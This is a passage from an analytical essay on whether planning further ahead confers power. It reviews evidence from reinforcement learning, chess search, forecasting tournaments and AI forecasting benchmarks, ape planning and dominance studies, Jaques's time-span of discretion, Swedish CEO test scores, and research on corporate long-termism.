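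*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the experimental pattern. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that shorter horizons may be especially useful when an agent can see only part of its situation. Most agents outside a laboratory, including companies and governments, can see only part of theirs.

Good predictions about the next step don't guarantee good long plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a program that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans with those predictions. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at planning for a distant goal. The versions also differed in how much recent history they used, so the cause is unclear, but the result is another reason to be cautious about estimating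 performance on long tasks from step reliability alone.

Jiang and colleagues' work supports the rival view that a longer horizon follows from general intelligence. In their experiments, longer plans became useful only once the agent understood its environment better. Building an accurate model from limited evidence is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. But the agents had long-term goals throughout, even when short plans were the best way to achieve them.

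### Lookahead in board games

Chess largely removes the problem of a faulty model, because the rules specify exactly what each move does, so it should be close to the best case for lookahead. In 1982, Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess computer Belle, reported matches between versions of the program that searched to different depths. Each extra ply, or move by one side, added roughly 200 rating points, though the gains shrank at greater depths. A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points between them.

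Those gains took a lot of computing power. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so even a program that ignores most of them has to do several times as much work for each extra ply. Belle needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving at a steady rate, and in fact its rate of improvement fell. An agent that doubled its computing power would gain much less than one extra ply.

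Better judgement about positions can replace much of this search. When AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in 2017, it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It had learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself. Lookahead still added a lot to the strength of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from the same year. Its neural network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching, about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the same program reached 5,185, a gap so large that the version without search would almost never win.

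In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to play chess without any explicit search. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. The network had learned from about ten million games that Stockfish had evaluated, so Stockfish had done much of the lookahead before the network played.

Human players also rely heavily on judgement. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players from club level to grandmaster to think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters found better moves, but they didn't look much further ahead than the weaker players or consider many more possibilities. The players differed more in what they saw at first glance. After looking at a position for a few seconds, the masters could reconstruct it almost perfectly, while weaker players forgot many of the pieces.

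De Groot's study doesn't prove that chess experts plan no more deeply than weaker players, though it is sometimes cited as proof. His sample was small and even his weaker players were experienced, so a difference in depth would have been hard to detect. Researchers also have trouble measuring how far ahead a chess player has looked, because the game is so complicated and people leave out much of their thinking when they describe it.

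Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They built a computer model that searches ahead from each position, sometimes overlooks part of the board, and discards moves that look bad. They fitted the model to each person's moves to estimate how deeply that person planned, and also checked the model against players' response times and eye movements. Planning depth increased with expertise, in the laboratory and among more than a million people who played the game on their phones.

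Experts in this game also overlooked fewer important features of the board, so the study shows that planning depth and skill rise together, but not that depth explains the whole difference in skill. Closer attention may make deeper planning more useful, because a player who misses a threat on the next move gains little from looking five moves beyond it. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of planning further ahead depends on having an accurate model.

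### How far ahead people can forecast

Outside games, agents have to predict a world whose rules they don't fully know. Barak and Edelman argue that chaos makes superior intelligence nearly useless for predicting events beyond some point in the future. Comparing the forecasting records of people of different ability tests this argument directly.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected the best-known records of forecasts. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, he asked 284 experts on politics and economics to estimate the probability of many future events. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that their accuracy declined toward chance for events about five years away. In advice that Barak and Edelman quote, he tells forecasters to concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty, where effort helps most. Simple rules are good enough for the easiest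 questions, and even sophisticated statistics do no better than guessing on the hardest.

Tetlock's later work shows that skilled forecasters can still see further ahead than others. Between 2011 and 2015, he helped run a large team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies, and identified the top 2% of its participants as superforecasters. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than ordinary participants were about events 100 days away. This advantage of at least 200 days could matter a great deal in business or war. But most of the questions concerned events less than a year away, so we can't tell from the tournament whether superforecasters would have a similar advantage at ten years.

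A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues covers longer periods, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years later. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than people who specialized in other subjects, but they had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecasts looked further ahead, though expertise hadn't helped there even in the short run. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, which gave the forecasters a better chance than they would have with, say, the price of oil.

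These findings support Barak and Edelman's view that skill helps less the further ahead one looks, but not the idea of a single horizon beyond which the future is equally unpredictable for everyone. How far ahead an expert can predict depends on the subject. A company planning a power station can rely on population forecasts for decades, while a company planning a fashion line can predict little beyond next year. An agent that recognized which parts of the future were predictable, and built its plans around those, could make long plans in a mostly chaotic world.

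### How AI forecasters compare

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of the public and superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters had a score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Extending the past trend, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a likely range from December 2025 to January 2028.

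If that trend held, the best models of late 2026 forecast about as well as the best people overall. The gap between them could still vary widely depending on how far ahead they forecast. A model might do better than people on next week's exchange rates, where it can process a lot of data quickly, and worse on next year's elections. For a question about power, the overall score is less useful than a comparison at each time horizon between the AI, skilled people and a simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

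Nobody can use ForecastBench to make that comparison over long periods yet. Some of its questions are about events as much as ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, so even its first three-year forecasts can't be scored until 2027. Researchers could get results sooner by asking a model about events that happened after its training data ended. However, a model whose data ended in 2023 could be tested this way over three years at most, and text about later events might have slipped into its training data. A model trained only on text from before 1990 would allow much longer tests, but it would have far less training data than current models.

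Until then, the claim that AI has little advantage in long-range foresight rests mainly on evidence about people. Some limits on human foresight come from the world itself and would apply to AI too, but Scott Alexander doubts that people have reached those limits. Superforecasters did better than ordinary participants partly by updating their estimates often and in small steps, which an AI could do every hour for thousands of questions.

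Forecasting tournaments also leave out a planner's ability to influence the events it predicts. A government that intends to build a railway can predict where the tracks will run in ten years better than any outside expert, because it chooses the route and pays for the work. An AI with few resources would have to forecast as tournament participants do, with little influence over events, but as it gained resources, it could make more of its own predictions come true.

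## What apes and monkeys show about planning and dominance

Apes and monkeys compete for food, mates and rank without money, laws or written contracts, and their groups weren't designed to reward foresight, as board games and forecasting tournaments are. If animals that plan further ahead usually came to dominate the others, that would be good evidence that planning confers power. Researchers would have to show both that these animals plan and that the better planners rise in rank, but they have almost always studied the two separately.

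### Apes that prepare for later

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to get a treat out of a device with a tool. They then blocked the device and let each ape take what it wanted from a mix of useful and useless tools before it left the room. When the ape returned an hour later, it could get the treat only if it had taken a useful tool and brought it back. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the researchers trained five apes of each species, and an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. When the wait was 14 hours, including a night's sleep, a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12.

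Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes had simply learned that carrying a tool earns food. They rewarded four other apes just for bringing the tool back, with no device to use it on. Two never brought it and the other two seldom did, Science News' *Mental Leap* reports. This suggests that the apes in the main tests carried tools because they expected to use them.

The best-known case of an ape preparing for the future is Santino, a chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden who threw stones at visitors. *Planning Primates* (Osvath, 2010), a thesis that includes Osvath's 2009 report on Santino, describes how the throwing suddenly increased in June 1997 and keepers found five piles of three to eight stones each on the shore of his island facing the public. A keeper watched from hiding for the next five days. Each morning before the zoo opened, Santino calmly took stones out of the moat and piled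 them up, and later in the day he threw them in an agitated display. The following year he also began breaking pieces of concrete off the island's artificial rocks. Over a decade, keepers saw him gather stones at least 50 times and break off concrete at least 18 times, but they never found piles when the zoo was closed for the season. Much of this record comes from interviews with three keepers. The keepers also had to remove the stones to protect visitors, so nobody could systematically track the stones from the moat to the crowd.

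Wild chimpanzees seem to plan as well. Janmaat, Polansky and colleagues followed five adult females in a West African rainforest for 275 days when fruit was scarce (*Wild chimpanzees plan their breakfast time, type, and location*, 2014). Other animals quickly strip some fruit trees, especially figs. The chimpanzees left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were going to eat from these trees, especially if the tree was far away. They also tended to build their nests in the direction of the next day's figs. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) adds that the females reached distant fig trees at about the same time of day as nearby ones, so the early start seems to have made up for the longer journey. Janmaat counted seven studies of planning in captive chimpanzees and only the 2014 study in the wild.

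The plans in these studies cover hours or, at most, a few days. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that males' long calls indicate where they will travel over about the next day. In the recent study *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, some captive bonobos arrived at a feeding device already carrying suitable tools. One of Osvath's orangutans kept a drinking tube for three days. In 2010 he described this as the longest continuous planning yet reported in a great ape, although food that required the tube appeared three times a day. Nobody has shown an ape preparing for an event months away.

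### The dispute over mental time travel

Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis doubt that such behaviour shows human-like foresight. Their article *The evolution of foresight* asks whether only humans are capable of mental time travel, which means imagining oneself in a past or future event. According to the related Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, other animals can't act to meet a need they don't feel at the time, as a person does when shopping for tomorrow's dinner just after eating. A chimpanzee that sets out for figs before dawn may already be hungry, in which case its trip is consistent with the hypothesis.

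*Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (Thom and Clayton, 2015) makes this objection to the breakfast study and adds that the females were adults who could have learned over many years which trees empty early. A stronger test would be whether a chimpanzee that started late would head for a different tree that competitors were less likely to have emptied. Santino's behaviour is harder to explain by present desire, because he was calm when he gathered the stones and agitated when he threw them. Suddendorf and Corballis accept that his behaviour has features that would normally indicate planning for a future state of mind, but they want systematic studies of how it began.

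Their main objection to the tool studies is that apes may learn over repeated trials to value the tool itself. They therefore want single-trial tests with new problems, and evidence from more than one area of life. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* replies that the demand for single trials is unrealistic, since nobody can tell an ape what is about to happen. It also argues that simple learning would not have produced such large differences between individual apes. The second argument is weak, because animals also differ in how quickly they learn.

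Osvath and Helena Osvath designed a 2008 experiment to deal with both objections. Chimpanzees and orangutans learned in one trial to suck fruit soup out of a box through a tube. Later, out of sight of the box, they could take either a grape to eat at once or the tube, which would get them soup 70 minutes later. They usually took the tube. When apes that already had a tube got a second choice, they took the grape every time, though they should have kept choosing tubes if they had merely come to like them. They also picked out unfamiliar objects that would work as tubes. Suddendorf and colleagues still thought that learning and present desire could explain most of the results, but conceded that the choice of unfamiliar tools was hard to explain without some foresight.

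Ordinary reward learning can explain some behavior that looks like planning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated Mulcahy and Call's tests with a model of such learning and reproduced the main patterns. The simulated animal picks up the tool because the tool has led to food before, and it never represents the later event. A value function can likewise lead an AI system to choose actions that bring later reward without representing later events. The dispute over mental time travel is therefore mostly about lookahead, or whether apes represent future events. Both sides can agree that some apes are patient enough to give up a treat now for a better one later.

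The difference still matters for power. A habit can guide an animal through a situation it has met many times, such as looking for food, but a male chimpanzee rarely has the chance to try to overthrow a leader. If apes plan only by habit, planning should help them more with finding food than with gaining rank.

### How males reach the top

Santino's planning can't explain his dominance, because he was already the dominant male when he began throwing stones. The only other male in his group died within a year of Santino taking over, and Scientific American reports that Santino killed him. Santino later threw the stones he had piled up at zoo visitors, who weren't competing with him for anything.

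Size and aggression help male chimpanzees, but small males can also become alpha, the top-ranking male. At Gombe National Park in Tanzania, an alpha named Wilkie weighed only about 37 kg and spent much of his time grooming others. Frodo, a later alpha who weighed over 50 kg, groomed others much less. Gombe's best-known case of ingenuity is Mike, a low-ranking male who became alpha in the 1960s by banging empty kerosene cans together as he charged. Jane Goodall saw him calmly collect the cans and watch his rivals for several minutes before charging. Mike planned ahead, but only by minutes, and his method worked because no other male had thought of it.

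Apes can also gain power through alliances. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal described a struggle between three males at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. The ageing leader, Yeroen, lost his position to Luit. Yeroen then supported a younger male, Nikkie, who couldn't have beaten Luit alone. Nikkie became the leader, but he needed Yeroen's help to remain so, and Yeroen could mate more often than his own rank would have allowed. Yeroen might have done all this without foreseeing the outcome, even though it looks like a long plan, because supporting Luit's rival would have benefited him at every stage.

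Long-term records from Gombe confirm that allies matter. In 2013, Ian Gilby and colleagues reported that males were more likely to rise in rank and father offspring if they formed coalitions with males who didn't form coalitions with each other. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) covers 56 infants with known fathers. It counts two males as having a strong tie if they spent an unusual amount of time together in small groups. A male one standard deviation above average in strong ties had 63% higher odds of fathering a given infant, after adjusting for his rank, age and relatedness to the mother. Males with more strong ties were also more likely to link allies who weren't allied to each other, and an earlier Gombe study had found that such males tended to rank higher the following year.

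A male who wanted that middle position would have to track everyone else's alliances. Feldblum and colleagues think a simpler explanation is more likely: males make as many friends as they can, and those with the most friends end up in the middle. The short-term benefits were also large enough to make friendship worthwhile without a plan to become alpha. Low-ranking males with a strong bond to the alpha fathered more offspring than other low-ranking males. Only 12 of the 36 males who lived to at least 16 ever became alpha, and among males below alpha, rank had no clear direct effect on fatherhood.

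Allies may help females too. In a recent study of sanctuary chimpanzees, *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi‐Free‐Ranging Chimpanzees*, some females outranked adult males. The study suggests that their friendships and coalitions may have helped, but leaves open whether stronger bonds led to higher rank.

Inherited rank depends even less on planning. Rhesus macaques have strict hierarchies, and females mostly inherit their rank, but the species did badly on a test of foresight that Osvath describes. The monkeys could choose a small or a large portion of food that made them thirsty, and those that chose the small portion got water back sooner. They kept choosing the large portion when the small one meant waiting 15 minutes for water, and switched only when it meant waiting less than a minute. A species can therefore have strong and lasting dominance even if its members show little sign of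 planning beyond the next few minutes.

Male macaques usually leave the group they were born in, so they can't rely on their mothers' rank. *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* describes middle-ranking rhesus males who formed coalitions and overthrew an alpha male. Their situation is closer to that of an agent that starts without position and faces opposition. It shows such agents can win by joining forces, but nobody measured how far ahead the males were thinking.

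### Whether cleverer or more patient animals rank higher

Few studies have tested whether a primate's cognitive scores predict its rank within a group, and they have mostly found no link. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that rank had no effect on performance in any task from a standard set of primate tests, in baboons, long-tailed macaques or two kinds of lemur. *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task* cites another study of long-tailed macaques, in which low-ranking animals made fewer errors on complex problems than high-ranking ones.

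*Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Gullstrand, Claidière and Fagot, 2024) is one of the most detailed tests of whether dominance rank is linked to cognitive flexibility. Eighteen baboons could use touch screens whenever they liked and earn food by choosing the right shape or colour. Once a baboon had mastered the rule, the computer changed it, and the researchers counted how often the animal kept following the old one. Rank had no clear effect on these errors. But the study had only about a 43% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out a modest link.

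Baboons with more social connections made fewer errors. Gullstrand and colleagues conclude that mental flexibility helps baboons manage their relationships, but practice could also explain the result. They measured connections by recording which baboons used neighbouring screens at the same time. The best-connected baboon contributed 1,672 usable test sessions and the least-connected only 39, so frequent users had more chances both to practise and to be recorded as connected.

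Personality ratings provide some indirect evidence about self-control. Weiss, Feldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success*, compared the ranks of 28 Gombe males with ratings by field researchers who had followed them for years. Males rated as bold and decisive tended to rank higher, while those with higher scores for "Conscientiousness", which covers being predictable and not impulsive, tended to rank lower. If self-control were the main route to power, more conscientious males should rank higher. But the Conscientiousness finding is doubtful, because the paper calls its main effect on rank significant while the results table gives a p-value of 0.658, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The raters also knew these males well, and a high-ranking male may seem bold because others give way to him.

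None of these studies measured how far ahead an animal plans. A fair test would measure planning, general ability and fighting strength in young males before any of them rose in rank, since rank can affect test scores, and then track which ones rose. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities* notes that dominant baboons may get better food early in life and can work on a problem without being chased away. Researchers would also struggle to separate self-control from intelligence, since the review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* reports that the two are linked in chimpanzees.

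Foresight may be most useful to animals that lack rank. Low-ranking baboons run ahead to reach food before a dominant animal arrives. The self-control review describes a female chimpanzee who knew where food was hidden and learned not to go to it when a dominant male could take it from her. The females in Janmaat and colleagues' study set out early and got to the figs before other species. In all these cases, planning gets an animal food that it might lose in a direct contest, but doesn't change who would win that contest. If low-ranking animals need foresight more, a study could find that good planners rank lower even though planning helps each of them.

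### Comparing species

Young children outperform apes on some tests of mental ability but not on others. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On physical tasks, such as finding hidden food and judging quantities, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special early talent for learning from others. That fits Henrich's thesis that human power comes from culture, but it can't rule out general intelligence as the source, because adults reason about the physical world far better than toddlers do. The social tasks may also have favored the children, because the apes had to read gestures from a human.

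*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* extended these tests to baboons and macaques. Apes did better than monkeys only on tasks involving space and tools, even though apes have much larger brains. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* warns that it is unclear whether many such studies would find the same differences between species if researchers retested the same animals.

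Humans aren't always more patient than apes. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2007) offered chimpanzees and people a choice between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited 72% of the time and the people only 19%. People were more willing to wait when the reward was money. They may also have had more to do with two minutes than captive chimpanzees did, and food probably mattered less to them. The experiment shows that a simple willingness to wait for a larger meal can't explain human dominance, though it doesn't show that chimpanzees are more patient in general.

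Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) compared self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, the animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The tube was then swapped for a transparent one, and they had to resist reaching straight for the food they could see. Species with larger brains generally did better. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, but species that lived in larger groups didn't, which gives little support to the idea that self-control evolved for social competition. In a later study, ravens did as well as great apes on the tube task with far smaller brains, so brain size can't be the whole explanation. The task also requires only a moment of restraint, and an animal that manages this may still be unable to stick to a plan for a month.

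### Why human dominance over apes is a single case

Humans control the future of every other ape species and plan much further ahead than any of them, but this doesn't establish that planning gave humans that control. Humans differ from chimpanzees in other ways that could explain it. They have brains about three times as large, use language, teach their children and cooperate with strangers. These traits probably helped one another develop, and they came together in this form only once. With one case and at least half a dozen possible causes, we can't determine which mattered most.

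Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans inherited many of the same traits from common ancestors, so they provide less evidence about what happens to a species without long plans than four independent examples would. Neanderthals would be a more useful comparison, because their brains were about as large as ours and they also made complex tools. They disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. But they also seem to have lived in smaller populations, and nobody can test how far ahead they planned.

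Barak and Edelman's comparison with hunter-gatherers suggests that brain size can't explain the recent growth in human power over other apes. Planning further ahead may have contributed, since farmers have to save seed for the next season and builders may work for years before anyone can use the result. But people could make these plans partly because they had calendars, writing and stores of food, which are products of culture.

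Humans came to dominate apes largely without intending to. People cleared forests to grow crops and sell timber, and the apes that lived there lost their homes. Many of those projects took years of planning, but hardly any were meant to gain power over apes.

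## What companies and their leaders show about planning and power

Companies offer a better test than groups of apes of whether planning confers power, because people in companies make plans that run for years, and high rank gives them authority over money and staff. In the 1950s, the psychologist Elliott Jaques proposed that a job's seniority depends on the length of its longest task. If he was right, more senior jobs have longer planning horizons.

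### Time-span of discretion

Jaques was a consultant to the Glacier Metal Company, a British manufacturer with recurring disputes over pay. He wanted a single measure for every job, from machine operator to managing director. Every job has a prescribed part, which a manager can check against instructions, and a discretionary part, which depends on the employee's judgement. Nobody can measure the amount of judgement directly, so Jaques measured how long an employee could exercise slightly poor judgement before a superior would notice. He called this the time-span of discretion.

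Managers usually have many tasks under way at once, so their time-span runs from when they receive their longest task to when it is due. For simpler jobs, an analyst has to work out how long slightly substandard work would take to come to light. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Grossman and Baker, 1969) uses Jaques's example of a clerk who should check 30 to 35 invoices a day. If the clerk checked only 28 or 29, the manager might need four working weeks to be sure something was wrong, so the clerk's time-span is four weeks.

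Jaques later divided jobs into levels that he called strata:

| Stratum | Time-span | Typical job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 months | Machine operator or clerk |
| 2 | 3 months to 1 year | First-line manager |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | Department manager |
| 4 | 2 to 5 years | General manager |
| 5 | 5 to 10 years | Head of a business unit |
| 6 | 10 to 20 years | Senior executive of a large corporation |
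| 7 | 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of a very large corporation |

The top band is hard to take literally, since few chief executives of large corporations stay in the job for 20 years.

Jaques's main evidence was felt-fair pay, his term for the amount that employees privately say would be fair for their work. He reported that people whose jobs had the same time-span named similar amounts, even if they did very different work. Richardson, in *Fair Pay and Work*, tested this at the American company Honeywell and found a direct relationship between time-span and felt-fair pay. The GO Society, which promotes Jaques's ideas, summarizes a thesis on two workplaces in which time-span had a correlation of 0.93 with a job's rank and 0.96 with its actual pay. The thesis did not cover felt-fair pay. Carraher and Chait (1999), in *Level of work and felt fair pay*, studied 152 public employees and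 found that their level of work predicted their actual pay and that their views of fair pay were stable over three months.

High correlations like these are less impressive than they look, because companies give senior people both higher pay and the longest projects. Almost anything that increases with rank, such as the number of people someone supervises, will also correlate with pay.

Laner and colleagues tried the method in factories around San Francisco. They considered it valuable for management jobs, which had no good alternative measure, but found it imprecise, partly because the result depends only on the longest task. Jaques described a plant manager with projects lasting two, three and five years, such as installing new equipment. Laner and colleagues found that the daily running of a plant involved no task longer than about a year and a half. An analyst who missed the manager's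 long projects would underestimate the time-span by about 70%, and these projects are easy to miss because they take up little of the manager's week.

The method worked worst for wage earners. Analysts disagreed about the time-spans of their jobs, and workers with the same time-span gave widely varying answers about fair pay. Glacier's own workers refused to let the company set their wages this way. Managers tended to see their subordinates' work as a continuous flow, so analysts had to teach them to divide it into tasks with definite ends. The theory therefore partly shaped the answers that were supposed to test it.

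Even a perfect measure of time-span would describe a job rather than the person who holds it, so a new chief executive gets a long time-span on the first day. Jaques also believed that each person has a maximum horizon, which grows predictably with age, and that companies should match people to jobs accordingly. As with apes, a fair test of whether longer horizons lead to power would have to measure people's horizons before any of them rose in rank.

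Time-span also leaves out what a person controls. By Jaques's measure, an archivist with ten years to catalogue a collection ranks above a trader who can commit $100 million in a single morning. Grossman, one of the three researchers in San Francisco, proposed counting the staff time, equipment and other resources that employees can commit before a superior checks whether they are using them well. This comes closer to measuring power. The thesis that found such high correlations also identified resources as an additional factor.

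### How intelligent leaders are

Sweden has unusually good data on whether leaders are chosen for their intelligence. For decades, nearly all Swedish men took military tests at about 18, long before any of them ran a company. A written test scored cognitive ability from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A psychologist also interviewed each man and rated qualities such as maturity, energy and emotional stability.

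*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to later careers, and Barak and Edelman cite its results. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors and 7.0 for academic economists. The chief executives scored highest in the interviews, with 6.8, compared with 6.5 for the doctors and 5.9 for the economists. They earned three times as much as the doctors.

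But the same data show that intelligence and power are correlated. All these groups scored well above average, and within politics and business, people in higher positions scored higher. Municipal councillors averaged 5.9 on the cognitive test, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4. Chief executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 5.8, almost a point below those at large companies. Family advantages can't explain most of elected politicians' lead over the general population, because their lead over their own brothers was 70% as large.

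Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. At companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion), chief executives had an average cognitive score of 7.2, only slightly below the doctors' 7.5. The interview score predicted who would become a chief executive nearly twice as well as the cognitive score did. Height also helped predict this, but much less than either score. This is the reverse of what Patel suspected about extreme power, which was that it correlates even less with intelligence than with height.

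The typical chief executive of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, and a better combination of cognitive score, interview score and height than 95% of them. But for every such chief executive, more than a hundred men with an even better combination worked in corporate management without running a large company during the seven years studied. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the pay gap between these chief executives and the general population.

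Better planning might explain part of the rest, but so might luck, ambition, experience or knowing the right people. The military tests can't settle this because they didn't measure patience or lookahead. Persistence was one of several qualities that raised a man's interview score, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

Company founders are especially useful to study because nobody had to appoint them. Adams and colleagues found that founders running their own family firms scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than chief executives of non-family companies of the same size. Heirs scored slightly lower still. Differences between industries accounted for about half of each gap. This suggests that intelligence is linked to high position partly because boards prefer intelligent candidates, and that the link would be weaker for people who have to build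 their own position.

### Why selection and pay don't reveal the cause

Boards may choose people for qualities that don't help them lead, perhaps including height. An important quality can also seem unimportant if everyone on the shortlist has it. If a board rejects all poor planners early on, planning ability won't distinguish the winner from the other finalists. Comparisons with doctors have a similar weakness, because medical schools select students by their grades. The doctors' high scores reflect what it takes to get into medical school, so we can't use them to judge whether a more intelligent chief executive would be more powerful.

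Selection can even make two helpful traits seem to conflict. Suppose a board considers only candidates whose scores for intelligence and social skill add up to at least 14. A candidate who scores 6 for intelligence needs at least 8 for social skill, while one who scores 8 needs only 6. Among the candidates the board considers, the more intelligent will tend to have weaker social skills, even if the two traits are unrelated in the population and both help people become leaders.

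Pay is a poor guide to differences in leaders' ability because it depends heavily on the size of the company. If one candidate would increase a company's value by 0.1% more than the next best, hiring that person is worth $10 million to a $10 billion company but only $100,000 to a $100 million company. Large companies can therefore have good reason to pay very high salaries for small differences in ability.

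### Whether a longer horizon pays

The best-known comparison of how companies with longer and shorter horizons perform is a 2017 study by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. It classified 615 large and medium-sized American companies using five financial indicators, including how much they invested and how often they only just met their earnings targets. Between 2001 and 2014, revenue at the companies it classified as long-term grew 47% more than at the others.

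This doesn't show that a long horizon caused the growth. A company with a popular product can afford to invest more and has less need to massage its quarterly earnings, so success could make a company look long-term. The sample also included only companies that had reported results continuously from 2001 to 2015 (Low, 2017), so it would exclude a company that bet everything on a distant goal and went bankrupt in 2008. The researchers didn't start out neutral, either. In McKinsey's *Long term value*, a member of the team says they "wanted to quantify what we instinctively believed to be true".

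*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) gets closer to showing cause and effect. Shareholders of American companies sometimes vote on proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results, for example by giving them shares that they can't sell for several years. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies where such a proposal barely passes with companies where it barely fails. A company where it gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so chance more or less decides which executives get the new incentives. Companies where a proposal passes easily may differ in many ways from those where it fails badly.

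Flammer and Bansal collected 808 votes held between 1997 and 2012, of which 65 fell within five percentage points of the threshold for passing. They fitted one curve to the proposals that failed and another to those that passed, then measured the gap between the curves at the threshold. On the day of the vote, narrowly passing a proposal raised a company's share price by about 1.1% relative to narrowly rejecting it. Two to four years later, annual operating income was higher by 0.9% of the company's assets, compared with a typical level of about 11%. Profits may have dipped slightly at first, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Companies that passed the proposals also spent more on research and produced more patents, including more that were highly cited and more that failed.

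This comes close to a fair test of planning. There was little sign that chief executives left after the votes, so largely the same people were running the same companies with more reason to care about the future. Their intelligence presumably hadn't changed, so the experiment supports the view that patience has an effect of its own.

But the effect is modest and somewhat uncertain. Few votes were close, and the estimate depends partly on the shape of the fitted curves. Flammer and Bansal used cubic curves, which Andrew Gelman and Guido Imbens later advised against for this kind of study, although quadratic curves gave similar results. The votes weren't binding, so some companies may have ignored them, which would make the true effect of the incentives larger than the estimate. The results also apply only to companies whose shareholders thought the executives needed longer-term incentives.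 In a survey that Flammer and Bansal cite, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice a worthwhile project to meet a quarterly earnings target. Planning further ahead could help executives this short-sighted even if extending a ten-year horizon to twenty years would not.

Later work supports this. In 2023, the economist Stephen Terry reported that companies that narrowly met analysts' profit forecasts had slower growth in research spending and were less innovative afterwards than companies that narrowly missed them. This suggests that some managers cut research to meet the forecasts.

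None of these studies measures dominance. A company can become more profitable without gaining any control over its rivals.

### Patience and wealth among individuals

If the theorem on patience and capital holds in real economies, patient people should end up richer. To test this, Thomas Epper and colleagues (2020) had about 3,600 Danish adults choose between smaller sums of money sooner and larger sums later, then used government records to find each person's position in the national wealth distribution. More patient people tended to rank higher, and had for years. The link was about as strong as the one between education and wealth.

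It also remained after the researchers adjusted for school grades, education, income, parents' wealth and willingness to take risks. Grades are a rough proxy for general intelligence, so this is some of the best available evidence that horizon adds predictive information beyond intelligence. It doesn't show that horizon is the better predictor, and grades partly reflect patience too, since students willing to work for a distant reward tend to get better grades.

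The direction of causation is less certain. The participants made their choices in 2015, after many had already built up savings, and having money may make it easier to wait for more. Epper and colleagues adjusted for earlier wealth and difficulty in borrowing, so this effect is less likely to explain the whole link.

An experiment would be more convincing, and one has been done with children. Sule Alan and Seda Ertac (2018) randomly assigned Turkish primary schools to lessons that encouraged pupils to imagine their future selves. The pupils made more patient choices, and still did almost three years later. They were also less likely to get low grades for behaviour. Patience can therefore be taught, at least to some extent, but researchers would have to follow these children into middle age to find out whether it made them richer or more powerful.

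Wealth is also only one source of power. Most of the variation in the Danish study was between ordinary households, and paying off a mortgage makes a household more secure without giving it authority over others. The study can't show whether billionaires are more patient than millionaires.

### Strategy without a plan

Companies can also write formal plans, which is different from being patient. Bert George, Richard Walker and Joost Monster (2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of strategic planning in companies and public bodies. Organizations that planned more tended to perform better, with a moderate average correlation. The correlation was strongest when the studies measured formal planning, such as setting goals and analysing the organization's surroundings, and when they measured performance by whether the organization achieved its goals.

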